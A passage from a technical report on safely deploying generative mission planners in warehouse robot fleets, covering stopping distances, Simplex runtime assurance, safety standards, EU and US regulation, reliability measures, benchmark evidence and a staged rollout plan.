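Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. Take a 300 kg robot that carries a 500 kg pallet at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.4 seconds and can brake with a force of 800 newtons. Its deceleration is the force divided by the total mass, or 800 / 800 = 1 metre per second squared. The distance is:

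d = 1.5 × 0.4 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.6 + 1.125 ≈ 1.73 metres

An engineer might therefore set a protective field of 2 metres, which leaves a little over 25 centimetres to spare. These values are illustrative, and a real site should measure the stopping distance on its own floor, with the heaviest load and worn brakes.

| Load and speed | Deceleration | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
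|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg at 1.5 m/s | 1.00 m/s² | 0.60 m | 1.13 m | 1.73 m |
| 800 kg at 1.5 m/s | 0.73 m/s² | 0.60 m | 1.55 m | 2.15 m |
| 500 kg at 0.75 m/s | 1.00 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.28 m | 0.58 m |

The second row shows how a planning mistake can defeat a safety device. A mix-up of units, for example, could send this robot to fetch an 800 kg pallet when its limit is 500 kg. Even though the scanner and brakes work perfectly, the overloaded robot is still moving at almost half a metre per second when it reaches a person who was standing at the edge of the field. A load sensor that stops the robot from lifting anything over 500 kg would prevent this, regardless of the plan.

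The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. The loaded robot takes 1.9 seconds to stop from full speed, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 3 metres in that time. Scanners can't detect people round corners either. A low speed limit is therefore probably the best protection where people and robots share an aisle, since halving the speed cuts the stopping distance by about two thirds.

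### A trusted controller in reserve

Engineers can apply the same calculation before anything enters the protective field. In runtime assurance, a simple program monitors a more complicated one and takes control away from it when a limit is near. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

- The high-performance controller drives most of the time. It can be a learned program that nobody knows how to verify.
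- The high-assurance controller is simpler and perhaps slower, but engineers can show that it keeps the robot safe.
- The decision module checks the robot's state and switches to the high-assurance controller when it detects an unsafe action.

For R1, the trusted controller could simply brake. If the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, R1 can travel another 0.15 metres before the next check. The module must therefore take over when R1 is within 1.73 + 0.15 = 1.88 metres of a closed zone, plus a margin for errors in R1's estimated position.

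*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the learned one does. This makes the design practical, because a program that only has to stop or retreat is much easier to verify than one that has to deliver pallets. The paper also describes decision modules that use real-time reachability, which means calculating where the robot could end up in the next few moments, quickly enough to finish before it gets there.

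An overly cautious decision module switches to the trusted controller too often and slows the work down. The trusted controller can guarantee recovery only from a set of states called its region of attraction. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that an overly cautious estimate of this region leaves the learned controller less freedom. Their design for mobile robots chooses among several trusted controllers and recalculates the safe region as conditions change. It stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and it also protected a robot driven by a controller trained by imitation.

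These two Simplex designs for mobile robots keep a robot on its path, which is a narrower task than planning missions. The planner that Eder and colleagues built for KNAPP's warehouses applies a similar idea to a whole fleet by allowing a move only if all the robots could still get back to safe positions. A site could also keep its old dispatching rules as a fallback if the generative planner fails. But a decision module reacts only to limits that someone has defined, so it would not stop R2 from carrying the wrong pallet to dock 2 by a legal route.

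### Harm that the robots' sensors miss

Robots can obey every speed limit, avoid every person and still cause harm.

| Wrong outcome | Why the safety layers don't react | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The truck leaves with P-203 instead of P-202 | The robot drives normally | A label scan before loading |
| An empty robot parks across a fire exit | A stationary robot looks safe | A zone where robots can't stop, with an alarm |
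| Heavy cartons sit on top of light ones | The total weight is within the limit | Stacking rules and a check of the load's shape |
| An oxidiser goes next to a flammable liquid | Each pallet is safe by itself | A fixed table of goods that must stay apart |
| R1 stops safely and blocks aisle 4 | The stop is the intended response | A limit on robots per aisle and a way to retreat |

Unstable loads are a particular problem because a safety layer can make them more dangerous by braking hard. A lightly loaded robot might be able to brake at 3 metres per second squared, while its cartons start to slide at 2. From 1.5 metres per second, braking at 3 instead of 2 stops the robot 19 centimetres sooner, but it may throw the cartons at the person the robot is stopping for. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks,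 so engineers have to account for the load when they design the stop.

Checks for incompatible goods should cover the destination as well as the route. Two robots can each bring a permitted pallet to the same truck and create a dangerous combination that neither robot can detect. A short program with access to the product records can check the whole truck each time the plan changes.

### When stopping everything is unsafe

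A single robot's safe state is usually standing still with its brakes on and its load lowered. A fleet can reasonably be considered to be in a safe state when no moving robot or unstable load endangers anyone, exits and rescue routes are clear, and the robots can stay where they are until people are ready to restart them.

Stopping every robot at once may not leave the warehouse safe. If each of 100 robots independently spends 1% of its time crossing an escape route, a sudden stop has a 63% chance of leaving at least one of them on it. Others may stop with a pallet half lifted or in the path of a fire door. Stopped robots can also block one that needs to move, such as a robot that has to back out so that another can leave.

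Sites can avoid much of this by deciding in advance where robots can stop. Before a robot enters an escape route, fleet control should release enough of its path for it to get all the way across and into a clear space. The robot can then finish crossing even if the wireless connection fails. Something may still force it to stop halfway, so staff also need a quick way to move a robot that has no power or connection.

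The right response depends on the problem:

- If a person is in danger, nearby robots stop immediately.
- If the planner fails, robots finish the jobs that have already passed their checks, and fixed rules take over.
- If the network fails, each robot drives to the end of its released route and waits.
- If the fire alarm sounds, no more robots enter escape routes, and any already there leave slowly if nobody is near them.

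The fire response needs the most care, because people may be running through the same space as the robots. Whoever is responsible for fire safety should decide on it in advance, and the planner should not be able to change it during an alarm.

Under the Machinery Regulation, when machines work together, their stop controls must be able to stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous, but they need not stop everything every time. The regulation also introduces a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery. CEMA, the European farm machinery association, says the machine sends alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

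### What the safety standards require

ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) specifies safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks and their systems, and how to verify that a truck meets them. It explicitly covers automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots, so it is the most directly relevant standard for robots that carry pallets.

In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, each part addresses a different stage:

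- Part 1, from 2020 and reaffirmed in 2026, specifies what the manufacturer must build into the robot.
- Part 2, from 2023, covers robots adapted for a particular application and site, including fleets.
- Part 3, from 2026, sets out the responsibilities of the companies that use them.

Part 2 is the most relevant to a planner because it treats the fleet as a system. Many integration mistakes would also fall under it, such as routing a safe robot across a busy walkway.

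ISO 10218 covers industrial robots such as the arms that pick or stack cases. Its first part, revised in 2025, requires safe design, risk-reduction measures, and information for users. ISO (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so an arm that meets the standard doesn't by itself make the whole picking station safe. The revision is the first major one since 2011 and makes functional-safety requirements more explicit, according to Control Design (2025). Functional safety concerns the parts of a control system that have to work for the machine to be safe, such as the circuit that stops an arm when someone opens a gate. The American version, R15.06-2025, also covers cybersecurity, according to ANSI.

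The published scopes of these standards are defined by type of machine, use and hazard, and don't set out separate requirements for learned planners. A truck that takes its missions from a language model still has to meet the requirements for driverless trucks, which is sensible because its brakes must work however the route was chosen. But a certificate for the truck isn't evidence that the planner chooses the right pallet, keeps incompatible goods apart or leaves the fire exit clear.

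### European law in late 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its definition of machinery includes groups of machines arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole. A fleet of robots under one planner could fit this definition, and the risk assessment would then have to cover how the robots affect one another.

A company that builds such a system for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Adding a generative planner later could count as a "substantial modification" if the original manufacturer didn't foresee the change and it creates a hazard that requires new protective measures. Developers should determine whether it does before they connect a model to a fleet that already has safety approval.

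The regulation has special rules for autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If such behaviour comes from machine learning and performs a safety function, the product needs a stricter conformity assessment that involves an outside body. It's debatable whether a language model with fixed parameters is self-evolving, so a developer can't be sure whether these rules apply.

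Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them in a safe state. It doesn't require a person to approve every plan.

A planner could count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product and that product needs an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component performs a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and automation or better performance alone doesn't qualify. But a component also counts if its failure endangers people or property, so a developer can't avoid the rules just by calling a planner an efficiency tool.

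Annex III of the AI Act also lists certain uses as high-risk, including systems that allocate work to employees according to their behaviour or personal traits. This could apply to a planner that schedules people alongside robots.

| System | Probable status | Main date |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that picks pallets and robots, with independent devices protecting people | Not high-risk | – |
| Planner that is the only thing keeping robots out of an occupied aisle | High-risk if the machine also needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
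| Learned detector that decides when a robot must brake for a person | High-risk if the machine also needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Planner that gives workers tasks according to their past behaviour | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

The first two rows may describe the same model with different safeguards around it. Independent safeguards can therefore reduce a developer's legal duties as well as the danger.

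The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any warehouse planner. Systems already in service by the relevant date generally stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, and switching to a new model might well be such a change.

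Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act's duties, including Article 14, will also no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, warns that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so borderline cases may become clearer.

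### Workplace duties in the United States

In the United States, the main duty falls on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty is the same whether a person, a solver or a language model planned the job. Federal workplace rules also require employers to keep exit routes clear and to store materials so that they don't slide or collapse. A robot parked across a fire exit can put the employer in breach of the law even if all its safety devices are working.

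## Measuring reliability before widening autonomy

A fleet that meets every safety standard can still miss truck departures every day. Before giving a generative planner more autonomy, a site's operators need to know how often its missions fail, how much harm those failures cause, and how far to trust these figures.

### Five measures and how each can mislead

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead alone |
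|---|---|---|
| Mission success | Share of missions that deliver everything requested on time | A robot that stops and asks for help counts the same as one that loads the wrong pallet |
| Harmful error | Share of missions that injure someone, damage goods, block an exit, miss a truck or ship the wrong stock | A fleet that barely moves has an excellent score |
| Intervention rate | How often a person has to correct or rescue the robots, per mission or per hour | The rate falls when people stop noticing faults |
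| Recovery time | Time from the first fault until normal work resumes | An average hides the rare blockage that lasts an hour |
| Throughput | Tasks completed per unit of time | Robots can work fast and damage goods along the way |

Butter-Bench, the office delivery test, shows the weakness of judging a robot by its success rate alone. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 picked out the right grocery bag but got lost while trying to confirm it, and gave no answer. Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure, the same as a wrong answer, although they point out that no answer is often better than an overconfident one.

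Amazon's data on a robot that stows items on fabric shelves separate failures the robot can retry from defects. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, had people label the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. The robot succeeded in 85.86% of attempts. In another 9.31%, it failed but kept hold of the item and could try again later. The remaining 4.83% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor, and 0.24% of all attempts damaged something. The system uses learned vision and prediction rather than a generative planner, but a warehouse could classify the outcomes of its missions in the same way.

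Measuring throughput alone would have missed most of this. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. If the defect rate was similar that month, each robot also caused about a dozen defects an hour.

Intervention rates are the hardest of the five to interpret. Suppose a site has 100 faults a week, and staff notice 80 and step in each time. After a software update, they step in only 40 times a week. The update may have halved the faults to 50, of which staff still notice 80%, or there may still be 100 faults, of which staff now notice 40%. Engineers can find out by planting 20 harmless faults, such as a stock record for a slot they have emptied. If staff or software detect 16, the first explanation is more likely. If they detect only eight, the second is more likely.

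### Twenty steps in a row

A mission with n steps succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of success is:

P(mission succeeds) = p<sup>n</sup>

If a mission has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed in about 82% of missions (0.99<sup>20</sup>), so nearly one mission in five fails even though each step looks almost perfect in a test. At 99.9% per step, about 98% of missions succeed.

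Recovery improves these odds a lot. If the robots recover from a share r of their failed steps, the effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. With p = 99% and r = 80%, it rises to 99.8%, and the mission succeeds 96% of the time. If there is enough time, recovering from nine failures in ten improves the odds as much as making every step fail a tenth as often. The two-pallet job has ten minutes to spare, which is enough for three recoveries of three minutes each but not four.

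A robot can recover only from a failure it detects. Hudson and colleagues found that dropped items and harmless failures had much the same causes, such as too little space in the bin. The failures were harmless when the robot detected the problem and kept its grip, but in the other cases it carried on and let go of the item.

Retries also help less when failures share a cause. One independent retry per step would raise the success rate of the 20-step mission from 82% to 99.8%. But if half of the failures come from a wrong map that also makes the retry fail, the mission would succeed only about 90% of the time, and further retries would barely help.

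Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also underestimate a mission's reliability when failures share a cause. If a wrong map ruins every step in 1% of missions and nothing else fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole mission. Engineers should therefore count successful missions directly.

### What a clean record proves

Serious errors are rare, so a site may run thousands of missions without seeing one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

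(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 missions without a failure, a site can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 missions a day, it could still average as many as 10 failures a day.

| Missions without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Possible failures at 10,000 missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
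| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every hundred days |

One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the site would need about 4,700 missions to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000. If staff notice only half of the failures, 3,000 missions with no recorded failures support a limit of only 1 in 500.

The formula assumes that missions are independent, but missions from one shift rarely are, because they share a map, a stock record and often a single type of order. Completing 3,000 missions without a failure on one quiet day is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than doing so over several months.

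### Nomagic's robots in live warehouses

The best-known field result from 2026 comes from Nomagic, a Polish company whose robots pick and pack orders. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, the company deployed a vision-language-action model at the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron, targeting the most common situations in which its robots got stuck and called for help. Nomagic says this roughly halved the rate of robot-caused interventions.

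Nomagic measured this drop in interventions itself. The baseline was presumably the same kind of robot without the new model, but Kahn gives no starting rate, number of picks, study period or control group. Without a starting rate, a halving could mean a fall from 20 interventions per 1,000 picks to 10, or from 2 to 1. An easier mix of products could explain part of the drop. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the claim from Kahn's article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

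The count covers only interventions that the robot caused, so someone has to judge the cause of each one. Nomagic (2026) also says in its announcement of the project that the robots work through nights and Sundays. If few people are around on those shifts, there may be no intervention when a robot drops an item and doesn't detect the drop. The announcement includes no reliability figures.

The claim is still plausible, partly because the company is frank about the model's limits. Nomagic told Kahn that its vision-language-action models don't yet reach 99.9% success alone, and that older, conventional software catches their errors. Its chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, said that 80% success is practically useless in a warehouse, and that needing a person even once an hour often makes automation uneconomic. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour would fail six times an hour at 99% success, and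 about once every 100 minutes at 99.9%.

*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), puts the reliability of deployed picking robots at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. Its main example is Amazon's Vulcan, which does the same kind of stowing that succeeded only 85.86% of the time in Amazon's own data. The robots may have improved, or the interviewees may have counted only failures that needed a person to step in. The review's estimate doesn't come with a definition of failure, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

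These systems handle items, and none decides which pallet goes to which dock. Comparable field data for generative mission planners, with a baseline and a mission count, don't seem to exist yet.

### Tests of learned skills on physical robots

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) is the most careful independent test of such models on order picking. Arkhangelskiy works for Positronic Robotics, which made none of the four models tested. A robot arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. All four models learned from the same 449 demonstrations. Software chose at random which model ran next, and the operator didn't know which one was running. For comparison, people steered the same arm remotely in 396 runs.

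| Model | Runs | Average time per item | Share of human throughput | Runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 165 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 165 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 151 | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 118 | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |
| Person steering the arm | 396 | 10.5 s | 100% | – |

The average time counts each item that the robot permanently lost as four minutes. ACT had the fewest interventions, so a site that chose its model by intervention rate alone would have picked it, but it was slower than the two leaders. Only safety stops by the operator counted as interventions. Items that fell outside the workspace did not, and dropping items was one of ACT's main faults.

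Which model came out ahead depended on how the same runs were summarized. GR00T completed the most items within 30 seconds, π0.5 had the highest share of human throughput, and ACT was the most likely to beat a person on a single item. There were too few runs to separate the top two.

An earlier presentation from the project, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), reported that the best model reached 5% of human throughput, with about four minutes between assists. This figure may be lower because it uses a different human baseline. *PhAIL* also mentions a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, almost four times as fast as people steering the arm.

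Success rates vary widely between tasks. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), each model attempted each task 20 times on a physical arm. Every model succeeded in 70–95% of attempts at moving pens, but none succeeded in more than 10% of attempts at sorting objects by colour. If a mission planner uses a single success rate for every "pick", that rate will be far off for at least one of these tasks.

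The choice of tasks can also change a model's overall score. *LM-X* (2026) tested π0.5 on seven tasks with 20 trials each, and its success rate ranged from 0% to 75%, with an average of 36.4%. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 averaged 50.7%, and the researchers' own model scored 73.5%. They ran these tests to promote their model, so a neutral laboratory might find a smaller gap. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes a shared set of 30 tasks on physical robots, with published videos of every test. On 11 of those tasks, π0.5 succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the model in *StarVLA-α* (2026).

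Twenty trials give only a rough idea of a success rate. If a robot succeeds 15 times out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Arkhangelskiy found that 13 well-known papers on such models typically ran 10–20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. He estimates that a simple comparison of success rates needs 600–1,500 pairs of runs to detect a difference of five percentage points. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports more than 800 physical runs of seven models, but each model attempted each variant of a task only once.

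Evaluators can have a stake in the results, too. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes problems at RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of models. Some volunteer teams often didn't finish the comparisons assigned to them. The leaderboard now marks models with few results.

### How well simulation predicts hardware

Physical trials are slow, so developers do much of their testing in simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) checked three simulators against 1,115 physical runs of five models to see whether each simulator ranked the models in the same order as the physical tests. The measure was rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

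The simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70, but these averages hid large differences. One simulator reproduced the physical order perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its order had no relation to the physical one when they changed the lighting and image quality. Briefly training the models on data from the best simulator raised that simulator's average to 0.875, although the researchers warn that too much of this training can hide how badly a model copes with new conditions.

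Other results give more reason to trust simulated tests. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated object-picking scores with results from 752 physical trials and found a correlation of 0.96. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7–14 percentage points below physical success, but the models ranked in the same order. Individual runs are harder to predict. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explains that a simulated run and a physical run from the same starting position may agree only weakly, so it averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a two-centimetre square to get a steadier estimate.

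Simulation therefore seems good enough to help choose between versions of a model. It can't establish that a harmful error occurs less than once in 10,000 missions if its success rates can be off by several percentage points. All these comparisons also involve robot arms, and a simulator that predicts grasps well may still model traffic, staff and stock poorly.

### Evidence that no longer applies

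A reliability figure applies only to the system and conditions tested. When Arkhangelskiy moved the camera and bin to the other side of the arm, GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), new objects in new positions cut the π0 model's success rate from 72.3% on the original tasks to 58.5%, and ACT's from 48.3% to 5.5%.

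Wording also affects performance. The models in *MolmoSpaces* did better when the prompt used phrases common in their training data, and GPT-5 solved fewer of Corrêa and colleagues' formal planning tasks when only the names changed. Demand can affect performance too, and the gains from Tang and colleagues' improved route planners mostly vanished when outbound tasks dominated.

A clean record provides no direct evidence about kinds of jobs it doesn't include. Suppose a planner has completed 30,000 missions without a harmful error, and the site then starts to handle chilled goods, which make up 5% of missions. At 10,000 missions a day, the record doesn't cover 500 of them. Earlier tests of the robots' brakes still apply, though, if the loads and the floor haven't changed.

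### A rollout in four stages

The safest way to collect new evidence is to increase the generative planner's authority in steps. For example, at a site that runs 10,000 missions a day and already has a working planner, engineers would first agree on what counts as a harmful error and how staff will detect it, so that nobody can change the definition after a bad week.

In the first stage, the new planner replays past shifts without commanding any robots. It must receive each record without later corrections, or it will have information that no live planner could have. Engineers know how those shifts ended, such as which slots turned out to be empty, but they can't observe how the floor would have responded to a different plan, so a person judges a random sample of the planner's plans. Reviewing 3,000 plans at 45 seconds each takes 37.5 hours.

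Next, the planner runs alongside the existing one on live data, still without controlling the robots. This exposes late answers, lost connections and outdated position data, which a replay may not include. Staff compare the two sets of plans and investigate the differences.

The planner then controls one zone with about 500 missions a day, while people supervise it. To make the comparison fair, the site should switch between the old and new planners at random. It should probably assign whole hours to each planner instead of single missions, because robots under two planners can block one another. Hudson and colleagues similarly assigned each arriving shelf unit at random to an old or new method of matching items to bins. The stowing rate rose about 6%, from 307.6 to 326 items an hour. Nomagic advertises a similar sequence for its own systems, with tests against a digital copy of the site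 before they go live and continuous A/B tests afterwards.

Finally, the planner gets more zones, one at a time. The numbers below suit this example, but a site with more dangerous goods would need stricter ones.

| Stage | Advance when | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past shifts | 3,000 random plans from at least 20 shifts contain no harmful error | One harmful error sends the planner back to its developers, and the count restarts with other shifts |
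| Beside the existing planner | 3,000 random plans from at least 14 days contain no harmful error, and 99.9% of all plans are ready in time | Two harmful errors in 3,000 reviewed plans, or fewer than 99% ready in time on any day, send it back to replay |
| One zone | 30,000 missions have no harmful error, staff or software detect 19 of 20 planted faults, interventions are no more frequent than with the old planner, and throughput is at least 98% of the old planner's | Two harmful errors in 3,000 missions, or twice the old planner's intervention rate over a day, return the zone to the old planner |
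| Wider authority | Each new zone follows another 30,000 missions without a harmful error, and control of the whole site follows 300,000 | Two harmful errors in 30,000 missions return the newest zone to the old planner |

In any stage where the planner controls robots, an injury or a near miss with a person ends the trial immediately. The site investigates before it counts anything else.

The 30,000 missions in one zone take 60 days, and the test is strict. A planner that causes a harmful error once in 10,000 missions has a 5% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of that error rate passes about 74% of the time. The withdrawal rule can take effect much sooner. If the true rate of harmful errors is 1 in 1,000 missions, there is an 80% chance of at least two within the first 3,000 missions, or six days.

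The planner goes back to an earlier stage after a change to the system. A new model or prompt starts again with replay, while the old version keeps running. After a layout change, the planner runs beside the existing planner again, because records of past shifts no longer match the floor. A seasonal change in demand may only require limiting the planner to one zone again until it has handled the new mix of orders.

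All the withdrawal rules depend on the old planner still being able to take over. Its map, stock feed and staff instructions have to stay up to date even when it controls nothing. The site can test this by switching one zone back to the old planner during a normal shift each month and timing how long the robots take to resume work.
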